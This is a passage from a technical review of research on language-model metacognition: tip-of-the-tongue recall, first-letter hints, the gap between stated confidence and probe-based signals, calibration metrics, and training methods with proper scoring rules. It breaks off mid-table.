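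If a first-letter hint worked only by narrowing the search, it should help much more when few words begin with that letter. Xia and colleagues split the English words into three groups by how many words share their first letter. The hint released 65% of words in the group with the fewest competitors and 56% in the group with the most, where the typical number of competitors was three times as large. The difference is small, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a larger one.

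Sok and colleagues found something similar with factual questions. They looked at questions where the answer's first token was not among those the model considered likely, and compared giving the model that token as a hint with the best result obtainable from the tokens it did consider likely. The hint's advantage was about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset began with that token, and 14–16 points when two to five answers did. If the hint worked by giving the answer away, its advantage should have been largest when it identified a single answer.

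They also compared the hint with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of the errors that the hint corrected in at least one of 16 reasoning attempts, compared with 59% of all its errors. The researchers treat one success as a sign that the fact is encoded and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with the source article and without thinking. One success in 16 is weaker evidence, because it can result from a search or a lucky guess. Still, the overlap suggests that the hint often brings out answers the model could have reached without it.

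### Looking for the name before the hint

Xia and colleagues say that separating retrieval from search would require evidence inside the model that the word is present before the hint arrives. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for such evidence in three small models, using descriptions of 200 everyday objects. He recorded the hidden activations after a model read a description and compared them with those produced by the object's name and by ten other names. In the middle layers, they were usually much closer to the activations for the right name than to those for the others.

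He then compared objects that a model named correctly with similar objects that it failed to name, even though it could match the name to the right description. The similarity measure showed no significant difference between the two groups. In a second test, he copied the activations from the description into a prompt that asked for a name. This made the right name more probable for both groups, but the increase was smaller for objects the model had failed to name. Information related to the name therefore seems to be present but weaker when naming fails.

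This doesn't settle the question, because a description and a name have similar meanings, so their activations could be close even if the model has not retrieved the word itself. When Cárdenas Piepereit removed the parts of the activations most directly tied to the name's tokens, the similarity hardly changed, which fits that explanation. A third method, which inserts the activations into another prompt and checks whether the model writes the name, performed close to chance. He also planned to test first-letter hints but did not run that experiment, so nobody knows whether these activations predict which words a hint will help the model recall.

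Current evidence suggests that models do more than guess from the hint, at least in English, but they may still be partly searching for a word that fits. The answer is *available* in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense whether or not the model searches, because a hint brings it out. Searching matters more for what the model can truthfully report. If it succeeds by searching, it may have known before the hint only how to check whether a word fits, and then "I would recognise it" would be more accurate than "I almost have it".

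### Why hints failed on other facts

Xia and colleagues also ran their test on 300 items that were not dictionary words: 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. Each of four models failed on 96 to 101 of them. Among the failures where the model could recognise the answer, a correct first character released only 6 of 303 answers (2.0%), compared with 63% for English words. A wrong first character released 4 (1.3%). Xia and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to words, but Sok and colleagues found large effects on factual questions.

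| | Dictionary words (Xia) | Other facts (Xia) | Trivia questions (Sok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | 21 attempts without a right answer | 21 attempts without a right answer | One wrong answer |
| Hint | First letter, stated in the prompt | First character, stated in the prompt | First token, placed in the reply |
| Comparison | New attempts without a hint | Wrong hint | The original answer |
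| Answers released | 62% in English, against 11% without a hint | 2.0%, against 1.3% with a wrong hint | 22–49% of errors |

One difference is the size of the hint. The first token in the trivia study averaged three to four characters, so it usually revealed more than one letter. But one letter also helps with trivia. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B had begun with the wrong character, restricting its first token to those that start with the right character raised accuracy from 12% to 36%.

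Accuracy also depends on how the model is given the letter. When Sok and colleagues placed a bare letter at the start of the reply, accuracy fell by 7–13 points. Familiar names are rarely split after the first letter in model input, and this model often switched to a different name, such as from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the letter in the prompt, so it can't explain their low result.

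Their stricter definition of failure is another possible cause. The trivia study counted a single wrong answer as a failure, and some of those errors would have disappeared on another try. Facts that a model fails to produce in 21 attempts are presumably harder to release. But the dictionary words had to meet the same strict definition, and the hint still raised their production by 50 points.

The choice of facts is the most likely explanation. Capitals and elements are widely known, so the 90 multiplication problems may account for most of the roughly 100 failures in each model. That would also explain why the number of failures hardly changed between models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, although larger models failed on fewer dictionary words. The standard prompt asked for a single English word, which is an odd way to request a number and may have caused some failures.

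Giving the first digit as a hint helps very little with multiplication. For 47 × 83, a rough estimate of 50 × 80 already gives about 4,000. A first digit of 3 still leaves a thousand four-digit numbers, so the model has to calculate the product, 3,901. A multiple-choice test is much easier because checking the last digit or the approximate size may be enough to find the answer, so models can recognise a product they have never stored.

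Xia and colleagues similarly suggest that the hint doesn't work on answers a model can derive from the question. That is true of products, but a country's capital can't be derived from its name. The 2.0% result is therefore weak evidence about names, places and dates, and it doesn't contradict the trivia study. Separate results for capitals and elements would help, as would applying the 21-attempt rule to ordinary trivia questions.

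### Asking about the right word

To compare a model's reports with these results, researchers have to make sure that it is reporting on the intended word. Xia and colleagues found that models often report on a different word when asked in a new conversation. One model correctly produced "adventure" from its definition. When asked separately for the first letter of the word being defined, it gave *E*, apparently because it had retrieved "escapade" this time.

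When asked for a word's first letter in a new conversation, models were right only 34–46% of the time, even for words they could produce. The researchers therefore also asked for the first letter in the original conversation, after telling the model that its answer was not the word they meant.

The revised method gave 100% accuracy on words the model could name, but this was close to a copying task because the correct word was already in the conversation. The result doesn't show that models know the first letter of words they *fail* to name. Xia and colleagues use it to support their way of asking questions, not as evidence of partial recall.

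### Reports of a tip-of-the-tongue state

If a model's "TOT" reports are informative, the model should give them more often for words it can recognise than for words it can't. Xia and colleagues measured this with an *odds ratio*, which is 1 when the reports are equally common for both kinds of word and above 1 when they are more common for recognisable words.

The odds ratio was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.50) within the original conversation and 0.90 (0.74 to 1.09) in new conversations. The second figure comes from a larger survey of 14 models in two languages, in which no model showed a significant positive relation in either language. Even in the "unilateralism" example, Qwen2.5-72B did not report a tip-of-the-tongue state. In a new conversation it answered "isolationism" again and, when told this was wrong, replied that it didn't know the word.

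How often a model reported the state depended mainly on its family. Across the 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B reported it 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words they recognised but could not name differed far less, at 364 for Gemma and 521 for Mistral.

The way the researchers asked also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 70B reported a tip-of-the-tongue state for only 10 English definitions when asked in a new conversation, but for 78% of its recognisable failures when asked after the researchers had rejected its answer. Reports became much more common but not noticeably more informative, which suggests that the models were responding to the situation rather than to differences between words.

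Despite these results, the reports could still contain information. The four models questioned within the original conversation had only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words each, so the tests could have missed a modest relation. Recognition is also an imperfect standard, since a hint released about half of the words that models had not recognised. A more direct test would check whether "TOT" reports predict which words a hint releases. The models had also not been trained to give these reports.

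The numerical feeling-of-knowing ratings did no better. Xia and colleagues compared them with four signals computed from the same models, using AUROC to measure how well each separated words the model could name from words it couldn't.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Variation among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Classifier reading the hidden activations | 0.58–0.72 |
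| Probability of "Yes" when asked whether it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |

The stated ratings were close to chance even after the researchers told the models to use the full scale and avoid round numbers. The last two rows both come from asking the model, before it tries to name the word, whether it would recognise it. The model's probability of saying "Yes" contained some information that the number it wrote did not.

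This table compares the ratings with whether the model named the answer, although the question was about recognition. Against recognition, as in Hart's method, the stated ratings were also at chance (AUROC 0.48–0.56). The computed signals were little better, apart from some weak evidence for the probability of "Yes" in English. The computed signals can indicate that a model is likely to fail, but not reliably whether it would recognise the answer.

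The other five models' average failure rate on a word predicted whether a model would fail on it with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, higher than any signal from the model itself. Most of what the classifier detects in the hidden activations may therefore be how hard a word is for models in general, so these results do not necessarily show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

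## What models say about their confidence and what their internals show

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, models' stated ratings barely predicted which words they could name, while probabilities computed from the same models did much better. Other studies also find a gap between the confidence models state and measures computed from the models, but the size and cause they report differ. This is partly because the studies measure different things, some before the model answers and some after.

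### Five measures of confidence

When a model is asked which band debuted at the Boardwalk in Manchester, researchers could measure its confidence in at least five ways.

| Measure | What it estimates | When researchers can read it |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK), for "I know" | The chance that the model will answer the question correctly | After the question, before any answer |
| P(True) | The chance that a particular answer, such as "Oasis", is correct | Once there is an answer to judge |
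| Semantic entropy | How much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning | After several complete answers |
| Hidden-state probe | Whatever researchers trained it to predict, often whether the answer is right | At any point, before or after the answer |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is, in numbers or words | Whenever someone asks, before or after the answer |

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads hidden activations. P(IK) usually comes from a similar component, an extra output that researchers add to the model and train.

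To calculate semantic entropy, software groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Oasis" and "the band Oasis" count as one answer. The entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A low value indicates that the answers are consistent, but they can still be wrong, as when Qwen2.5-72B wrongly answered "isolationism" every time and its semantic entropy was zero.

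None of these measures is quite a feeling of knowing. P(IK) comes closest because it doesn't require an answer, but it predicts whether the model will produce the right answer, not whether the model would recognise it. P(IK) should be low both for a model that never learned where Oasis first played and for one that would immediately pick Oasis from a list.

Besides AUROC, many of these studies report *expected calibration error*. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Perfect calibration gives zero. In the earlier example, the model had a confidence of 0.9 in each of six right answers and 0.8 in each of four wrong ones. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, which is very poor even though its AUROC is 1.

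### Where the measures came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(IK) and P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without fine-tuning. For P(True), a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. Larger models did this better, and models also improved when they saw many of their own sampled answers before judging one. Judging their own answers was still harder than judging other statements, because models tend to find their own answers plausible.

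For P(IK), the researchers sampled the model's answers to each question and trained it to predict what share would be right. After training on trivia, the model could also predict to some extent which maths and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source text or a useful hint for a maths problem, although the training had included neither.

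Kadavath and colleagues recognized that a model might learn how hard a question is in general instead of what it knows. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small. Xia and colleagues' results raise the same doubt about whether models in later work learned what they know or only general difficulty.

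These early experiments mostly used probabilities, which people who chat with a model usually can't see. Researchers have since turned to the confidence that models state in text, which predicted accuracy poorly in the first results before special training. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that confidence stated before answering was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy across ten models and five datasets. Researchers have also begun to change models' hidden activations to find out where a stated rating comes from.

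### One model, three ways of asking

If stated confidence reflected a stable internal estimate, the wording of the request should matter little. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence in three forms:

- a number from 0 to 100
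- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with +1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Before the experiment, the researchers decided that rank correlations of at least 0.60 would count as agreement. They found 0.13 between numerical ratings and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices to answer or not, and −0.07 between numerical ratings and those choices. About 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, but the model chose not to answer in 27% of those cases. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should have answered.

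When almost every number is above 90, the numbers vary little, which lowers their correlations with other measures. Larger models may also behave more consistently. But for these models, a statement such as "95% sure" poorly predicts even what the same model will do when wrong answers lose points.

### An evaluation formed after the answer

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could evaluate its answer immediately and use that evaluation later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, followed by instructions to rate its confidence.

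The line break just after the answer and the colon after which the model writes its rating were the two places in this text that mattered. A language model computes the activations at each token only from that token and earlier ones, so at the line break it has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the activations there already determine the rating, the model must have formed its evaluation without being asked.

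The researchers intervened in four ways:

1. **Steering.** They added a pattern typical of high or low confidence to the activations at the line break, and the rating rose or fell. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25, whereas the same change at the colon worked best in layers 30–35.
2. **Restoring.** They replaced the answer's activations with averages, which drove high ratings down to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back.
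3. **Swapping.** They copied line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
4. **Blocking.** They stopped the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer, which changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Cutting its link to the line break changed about 21%.

Steering, restoring and swapping had no comparable effect at the next token, so general disruption alone does not explain the results. The blocking result is less secure because it appeared with a short prompt but not with the original long one, perhaps because the information can also travel through the many tokens in between. Most of the findings also held for a smaller Qwen model, a reasoning model, and maths and multiple-choice questions.

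This is good evidence that stated confidence is more than a number made up on request. It also doesn't just reflect token probabilities, which explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. However, the stated ratings were slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75), and they had an expected calibration error of 0.12.

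This evaluation concerns an answer the model has already given, which matters for partial recall. Changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on the rating. If a model writes "isolationism" and then gives a low confidence rating, it may be correctly reporting that this answer fits badly, but the rating does not show whether the model would recognise "unilateralism".

### Why stated confidence departs from accuracy

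Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models just before they answered. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In one prompt, they asked a model only to answer a question, and in another, only to rate its chance of answering correctly, without trying to answer it.

One probe was trained to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the rating it would state. The first probe used activations from before the model began to answer, and in Qwen2.5 7B its output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. So before the model answers, its activations already contain useful information about its chance of being right, even though its stated rating is poorly calibrated.

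Each probe defines a direction in activation space along which its predicted value rises. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when stating a rating.

The geometry alone doesn't prove this, because values along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated across activations. The accuracy probe also learns from thousands of marked answers, so it may pick up which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong rather than an estimate of success that the model has already made.

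In a third condition, the model had to rate its confidence and also solve the problem. The direction for high ratings pointed partly against the direction for high accuracy, with a similarity as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only gave a rating. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. The name is misleading, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. At most, the instruction to solve the problem changed how the model prepared its rating.

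They then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each question, the probe estimated the chance of success, and they steered the model towards stating that number. On maths problems, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The probe supplied the estimate and the model only stated it, so the result does not show that a model can read its own activations. Other researchers try to close the gap by training, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

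### When only the scale is wrong

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. They compared its stated confidence with a probe that read its activations late in its reasoning. The two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but stated confidence had about twice the probe's expected calibration error (0.093 versus 0.044).

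The model was overconfident at the top of its confidence range. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would improve calibration without changing AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence ratings.

The probe had an advantage here because its training on marked forecasts had already fitted it to the right scale. In a separate maths test, the researchers did rescale the ratings of a model trained to state calibrated confidence. Its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

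Rescaling would not be enough for the two general-purpose models in the study, because their probes also discriminated better.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Some of the reasoning that the probes read already contained the model's answer or its probability. Without those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. So at least for GLM-4.5-Air, the stated rating leaves out information about which forecasts are right.

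Conversely, good calibration can hide poor discrimination. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence, converted from labels to calibrated probabilities, had a lower expected calibration error (0.037) than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.070), but it did so by staying close to the average success rate. The researchers also measured *resolution*, which is higher when accuracy differs more between confident and unconfident answers. Agreement among samples scored 0.064 and stated confidence 0.032, so agreement was better for deciding which answers to trust, despite its higher calibration error.

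### Detecting an error without predicting failure

In the forecasting study, the probe and the stated rating were both about whether the forecast would be right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used a probe to measure something different. They gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters arithmetic problems that take two to four steps, with the earlier steps already filled in. In some versions, they made one of those steps wrong without telling the model, for instance by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied.

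A probe could distinguish corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. It also worked on kinds of error that were missing from its training data. But it could not predict which corrupted problems the model would get wrong after getting the clean version right, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53, about chance.

The models' text gave almost no sign of the error. The standard models never hedged. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers rated at the top were wrong about as often as those rated at the bottom. Goel and colleagues conclude that stated confidence acts as a *plausibility filter*, which passes or fails an answer based on whether it looks reasonable, not on the steps that produced it.

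Their title goes further than the evidence by suggesting that the models knew about the error and didn't report it. The researchers acknowledge that a probe shows that activations differ between clean and corrupted problems, but not that the model uses the difference. The failure result may also rest on few cases, because the standard models solved less than a third of even the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered that share by no more than about 8 percentage points.

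The plausibility filter is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' findings. Checking how well an answer fits the question could work tolerably for trivia, where a wrong answer often fits badly, but in a chain of arithmetic a wrong total can look as reasonable as the right one.

### Before and after the answer

Confidence ratings given before an answer have done poorly and those given afterwards have done better, but these results come mostly from different models and questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two by asking the same models for a rating before and after they answer. With 1,800 questions in each subject, the later ratings were better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly every setting. The improvement was usually modest, and it was largest for maths, where working through a problem can reveal an inconsistency.

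Timing therefore explains part of the conflict, but less than the contrast between a near-zero correlation and an AUROC of 0.71 suggests. The rest probably comes from differences in models, questions and prompts, since Ghosh and colleagues found that wording alone can change the ratings completely.

More reasoning does not always improve a model's confidence ratings. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without its usual reasoning. Its stated confidence hardly changed (the rank correlation between ratings with and without reasoning was 0.90), and on 67% of questions it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at assessing them.

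The evidence is reasonably consistent if we separate judgments made before an answer from those made after it, and internal signals from stated ratings. Before a model answers, its activations can predict whether it will succeed, but models that haven't been trained to report confidence make little use of this information in their ratings. After a model answers, its rating draws on a real evaluation of the answer and separates right from wrong moderately well, though the ratings are often too high and users would have to correct for that. When a model reports partial recall, it has no right answer to evaluate, so it has to rely on the first kind of judgment, where stated confidence is weakest.

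### How much the question gives away

Even when probes succeed before a model answers, much of that success may come from the question itself. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its sampled answers would agree with one another. For factual questions, the probes usually worked within the first few layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, a simple classifier that counted the words in the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became useful. Probes in later layers did better, so the activations do add information beyond word counts, but early success is not evidence that the model has already searched for the answer.

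Other comparisons also find that hidden activations add little to cheaper signals:

- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved predictions of correctness by 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt.
- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to signals from the model's output raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers exist, the gain was at most 0.004, but there the other signals were already almost perfect.

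Comparing answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that activations early in a model's reasoning add little beyond difficulty across questions, but can still separate a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, which ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", also compared answers within a question. Activations can therefore hold information about a particular answer even where most of a probe's overall score reflects the question.

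### Recall is not truth

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect this weakness. A model's activations must contain the choice between refusing and making something up, because the model produces that choice. But correctness depends on the world, and a model can produce an answer without any representation of whether it is correct.

Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on real associations look much like correct answers inside a model. They argue that hidden activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. That association could help a model say correctly that he worked there, but it could also lead the model to say that he was born there rather than in Honolulu.

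The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". When a model completed one wrongly, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as *associated* with the subject, and otherwise as *unassociated*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

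| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All four signals were good at separating correct answers from errors that ignored the subject. On associated errors, the probes did much worse and the other two signals did no better than chance. Associated errors also made up a larger share of errors on the subjects people are likely to ask about, rising from about 1% for the least popular subjects to 29% for the most popular.

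The sorting method partly accounts for this result. It selects errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, but it doesn't filter the correct answers in the same way. Cheang and colleagues accept that this makes some similarity inevitable, but they note that correct answers and associated errors also looked alike on measures not used for sorting, such as the strength of the activations for the subject's name. The finding suggests that activations reveal only a limited amount about truth, but an AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, and most errors were of the kind that probes detect well.

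The same limit appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had been answering correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals for that group to only 33%. The model had learned to refuse when it recalled nothing about the subject, but it could hardly tell a true association from a false one.

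This matters less for a report of recall than for a report of correctness. "I associate Obama with Chicago, but I'm not sure he was born there" would accurately describe such a state, even though Chicago is the wrong answer. The activations may not support "I'm 90% sure he was born in Chicago." In Koriat's experiment with strings of letters, people's feeling of knowing had the same limit but still predicted recognition, because 89% of the letters they recalled were right. In Llama, correct answers outnumbered associated errors by only about 2.5 to 1, so a sense of having recalled something would be a weaker guide.

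A signal of recall may reflect how much the model has stored about Obama, like the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found, rather than whether it links his birth to Honolulu. Recognition depends on that link, so the signal alone does not establish a feeling of knowing. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models to state their confidence. To test whether such a signal could support "I would recognise it", researchers would need to offer Honolulu among other cities and check whether models choose it more often when the signal is strong.

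## Training a model to report its state of recall

Before a model answers, its hidden activations hold useful information about whether it will succeed, but its stated confidence reflects little of that information. Developers can try to fix this by training the model on examples of accurate reports of its recall. But they can't write those examples from the questions alone, because knowledge differs between models and changes with further training.

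### Where the labels come from

Researchers therefore test the model first and turn the results into *labels*, the reports they will train it to give. They can do this in several ways.

| Basis of the label | How researchers get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One marked answer | Ask once and check the answer key | A lucky guess counts as knowledge |
| Share of right answers | Ask ten or more times and mark every reply | It misses answers the model can only recognise |
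| Agreement among answers | Ask many times and compare the replies with each other | A consistent error counts as certainty |
| Recognition and hint tests | Offer options, or part of the answer | They take many more runs, and a model may pass by elimination |

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set once and split the questions by whether it answered correctly. In the main version, the training text gave the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, the training text gave an expression of uncertainty instead of an answer for the questions the model had got wrong, which taught it to refuse. Neither version has a label for partial recall, so a model that can recall only the season of a birthday gets the same label as one that can recall nothing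 about it.

The researchers tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters using average precision, a score that is high when a model's most confident answers are right. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the margin exceeded three points only with the largest model.

In another version, the researchers sorted the questions without checking the model's answers, although the training text still included the correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half whose answers varied most "unsure". Because that share is fixed, a model that could answer 90% of the questions correctly would still learn to express doubt about half of them.

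### A reward for honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels by grading each new answer as the model produces it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer along with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The model received one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer therefore earned 1 − (1 − *q*)² points and a wrong one earned −*q*².

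Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The model therefore earns most by stating the true probability. It then earns *p*² on average, which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

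| Stated confidence | Expected reward if *p* = 0.3 | Expected reward if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

A scoring rule is called *proper* if honest probabilities get the best expected score. A proper rule can still favor wrong answers when the model also chooses the answer. With the squared penalty alone, a model that is 60% likely to be right and says so loses 0.24 points on average. It would lose nothing if it gave an answer that is certainly wrong and stated a confidence of 0. The extra point for a right answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 0.36 on average and the wrong answer still earns 0.

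The logarithmic score is also proper, but even with a point added for a right answer, it can reward deliberate nonsense over an honest attempt. It adds ln *q* when the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. At *p* = 0.6, an honest model would earn about 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while deliberate nonsense could earn 0. Nonsense would score higher whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for the squared penalty and for other proper rules with bounded penalties, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

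Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including two that require recalling facts from memory.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
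|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the similar questions, asking the model to analyse its uncertainty without changing the reward lowered the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The calibration error on the other sets was still large, at 0.21.

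The improvement in discrimination was less impressive. In the model rewarded only for right answers, the average token probability of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the similar questions, slightly higher than the trained confidence did. The experiment also taught the model mainly to notice missing evidence in a text, which may differ from noticing a gap in memory. The confidence still applies to a complete answer, so it can't indicate that the model would recognise an answer it failed to give.

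### New facts make old reports unreliable

A label is accurate only for the version of the model that researchers tested. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training adds knowledge. Before a model answered, they asked it, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They scored its judgment as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call this a functional feeling of knowing, but like P(IK), it predicts whether the model will produce the answer, not whether the model would recognise it.

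They fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on new facts. All seven became more accurate, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of their judgments fell in six. In Qwen2.5 3B it fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. The other five declines were small, between 0.016 and 0.042, but two of those models had started near chance, so their scores had little room to fall.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, with 5,000 trivia questions for training and 1,000 for testing. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training questions from 68% to 87%, but on the test questions it lowered accuracy from 67% to 55% and AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519. Three repeat runs with somewhat different settings gave an average AUROC of 0.627, so how far AUROC falls depends on the training settings.

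Fu and colleagues use two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter holds the new facts and the other the judgment. Training has three stages.

The first stage teaches the facts while changing the model as little as possible. The model answers each question 32 times in its own words. If it writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the researchers replace only her name with "Jane Austen". The loss, which training minimizes, is the sum of −ln *P* over only the tokens of the answer, where *P* is the probability the model gives each token. The researchers save several versions of the adapter, called checkpoints, during training.

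In the second stage, they test every checkpoint on the training questions and train the judgment adapter to predict which ones each checkpoint gets right. If *J* is the judgment score, the loss is −ln *J* when the checkpoint's answer is right and −ln(1 − *J*) when it is wrong. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The same question may have the label "no" at an early checkpoint and "yes" at a later one, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one label per question. The loss is the logarithmic score again, but here the model can't reduce it by answering badly, because the researchers have already marked the answers.

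The third stage uses reinforcement learning to train the whole response. The model writes brief reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. The main part of the reward depends on whether the question was labelled answerable for that model.

| Question labelled | Model's judgment | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Yes | Right answer | +2.0 |
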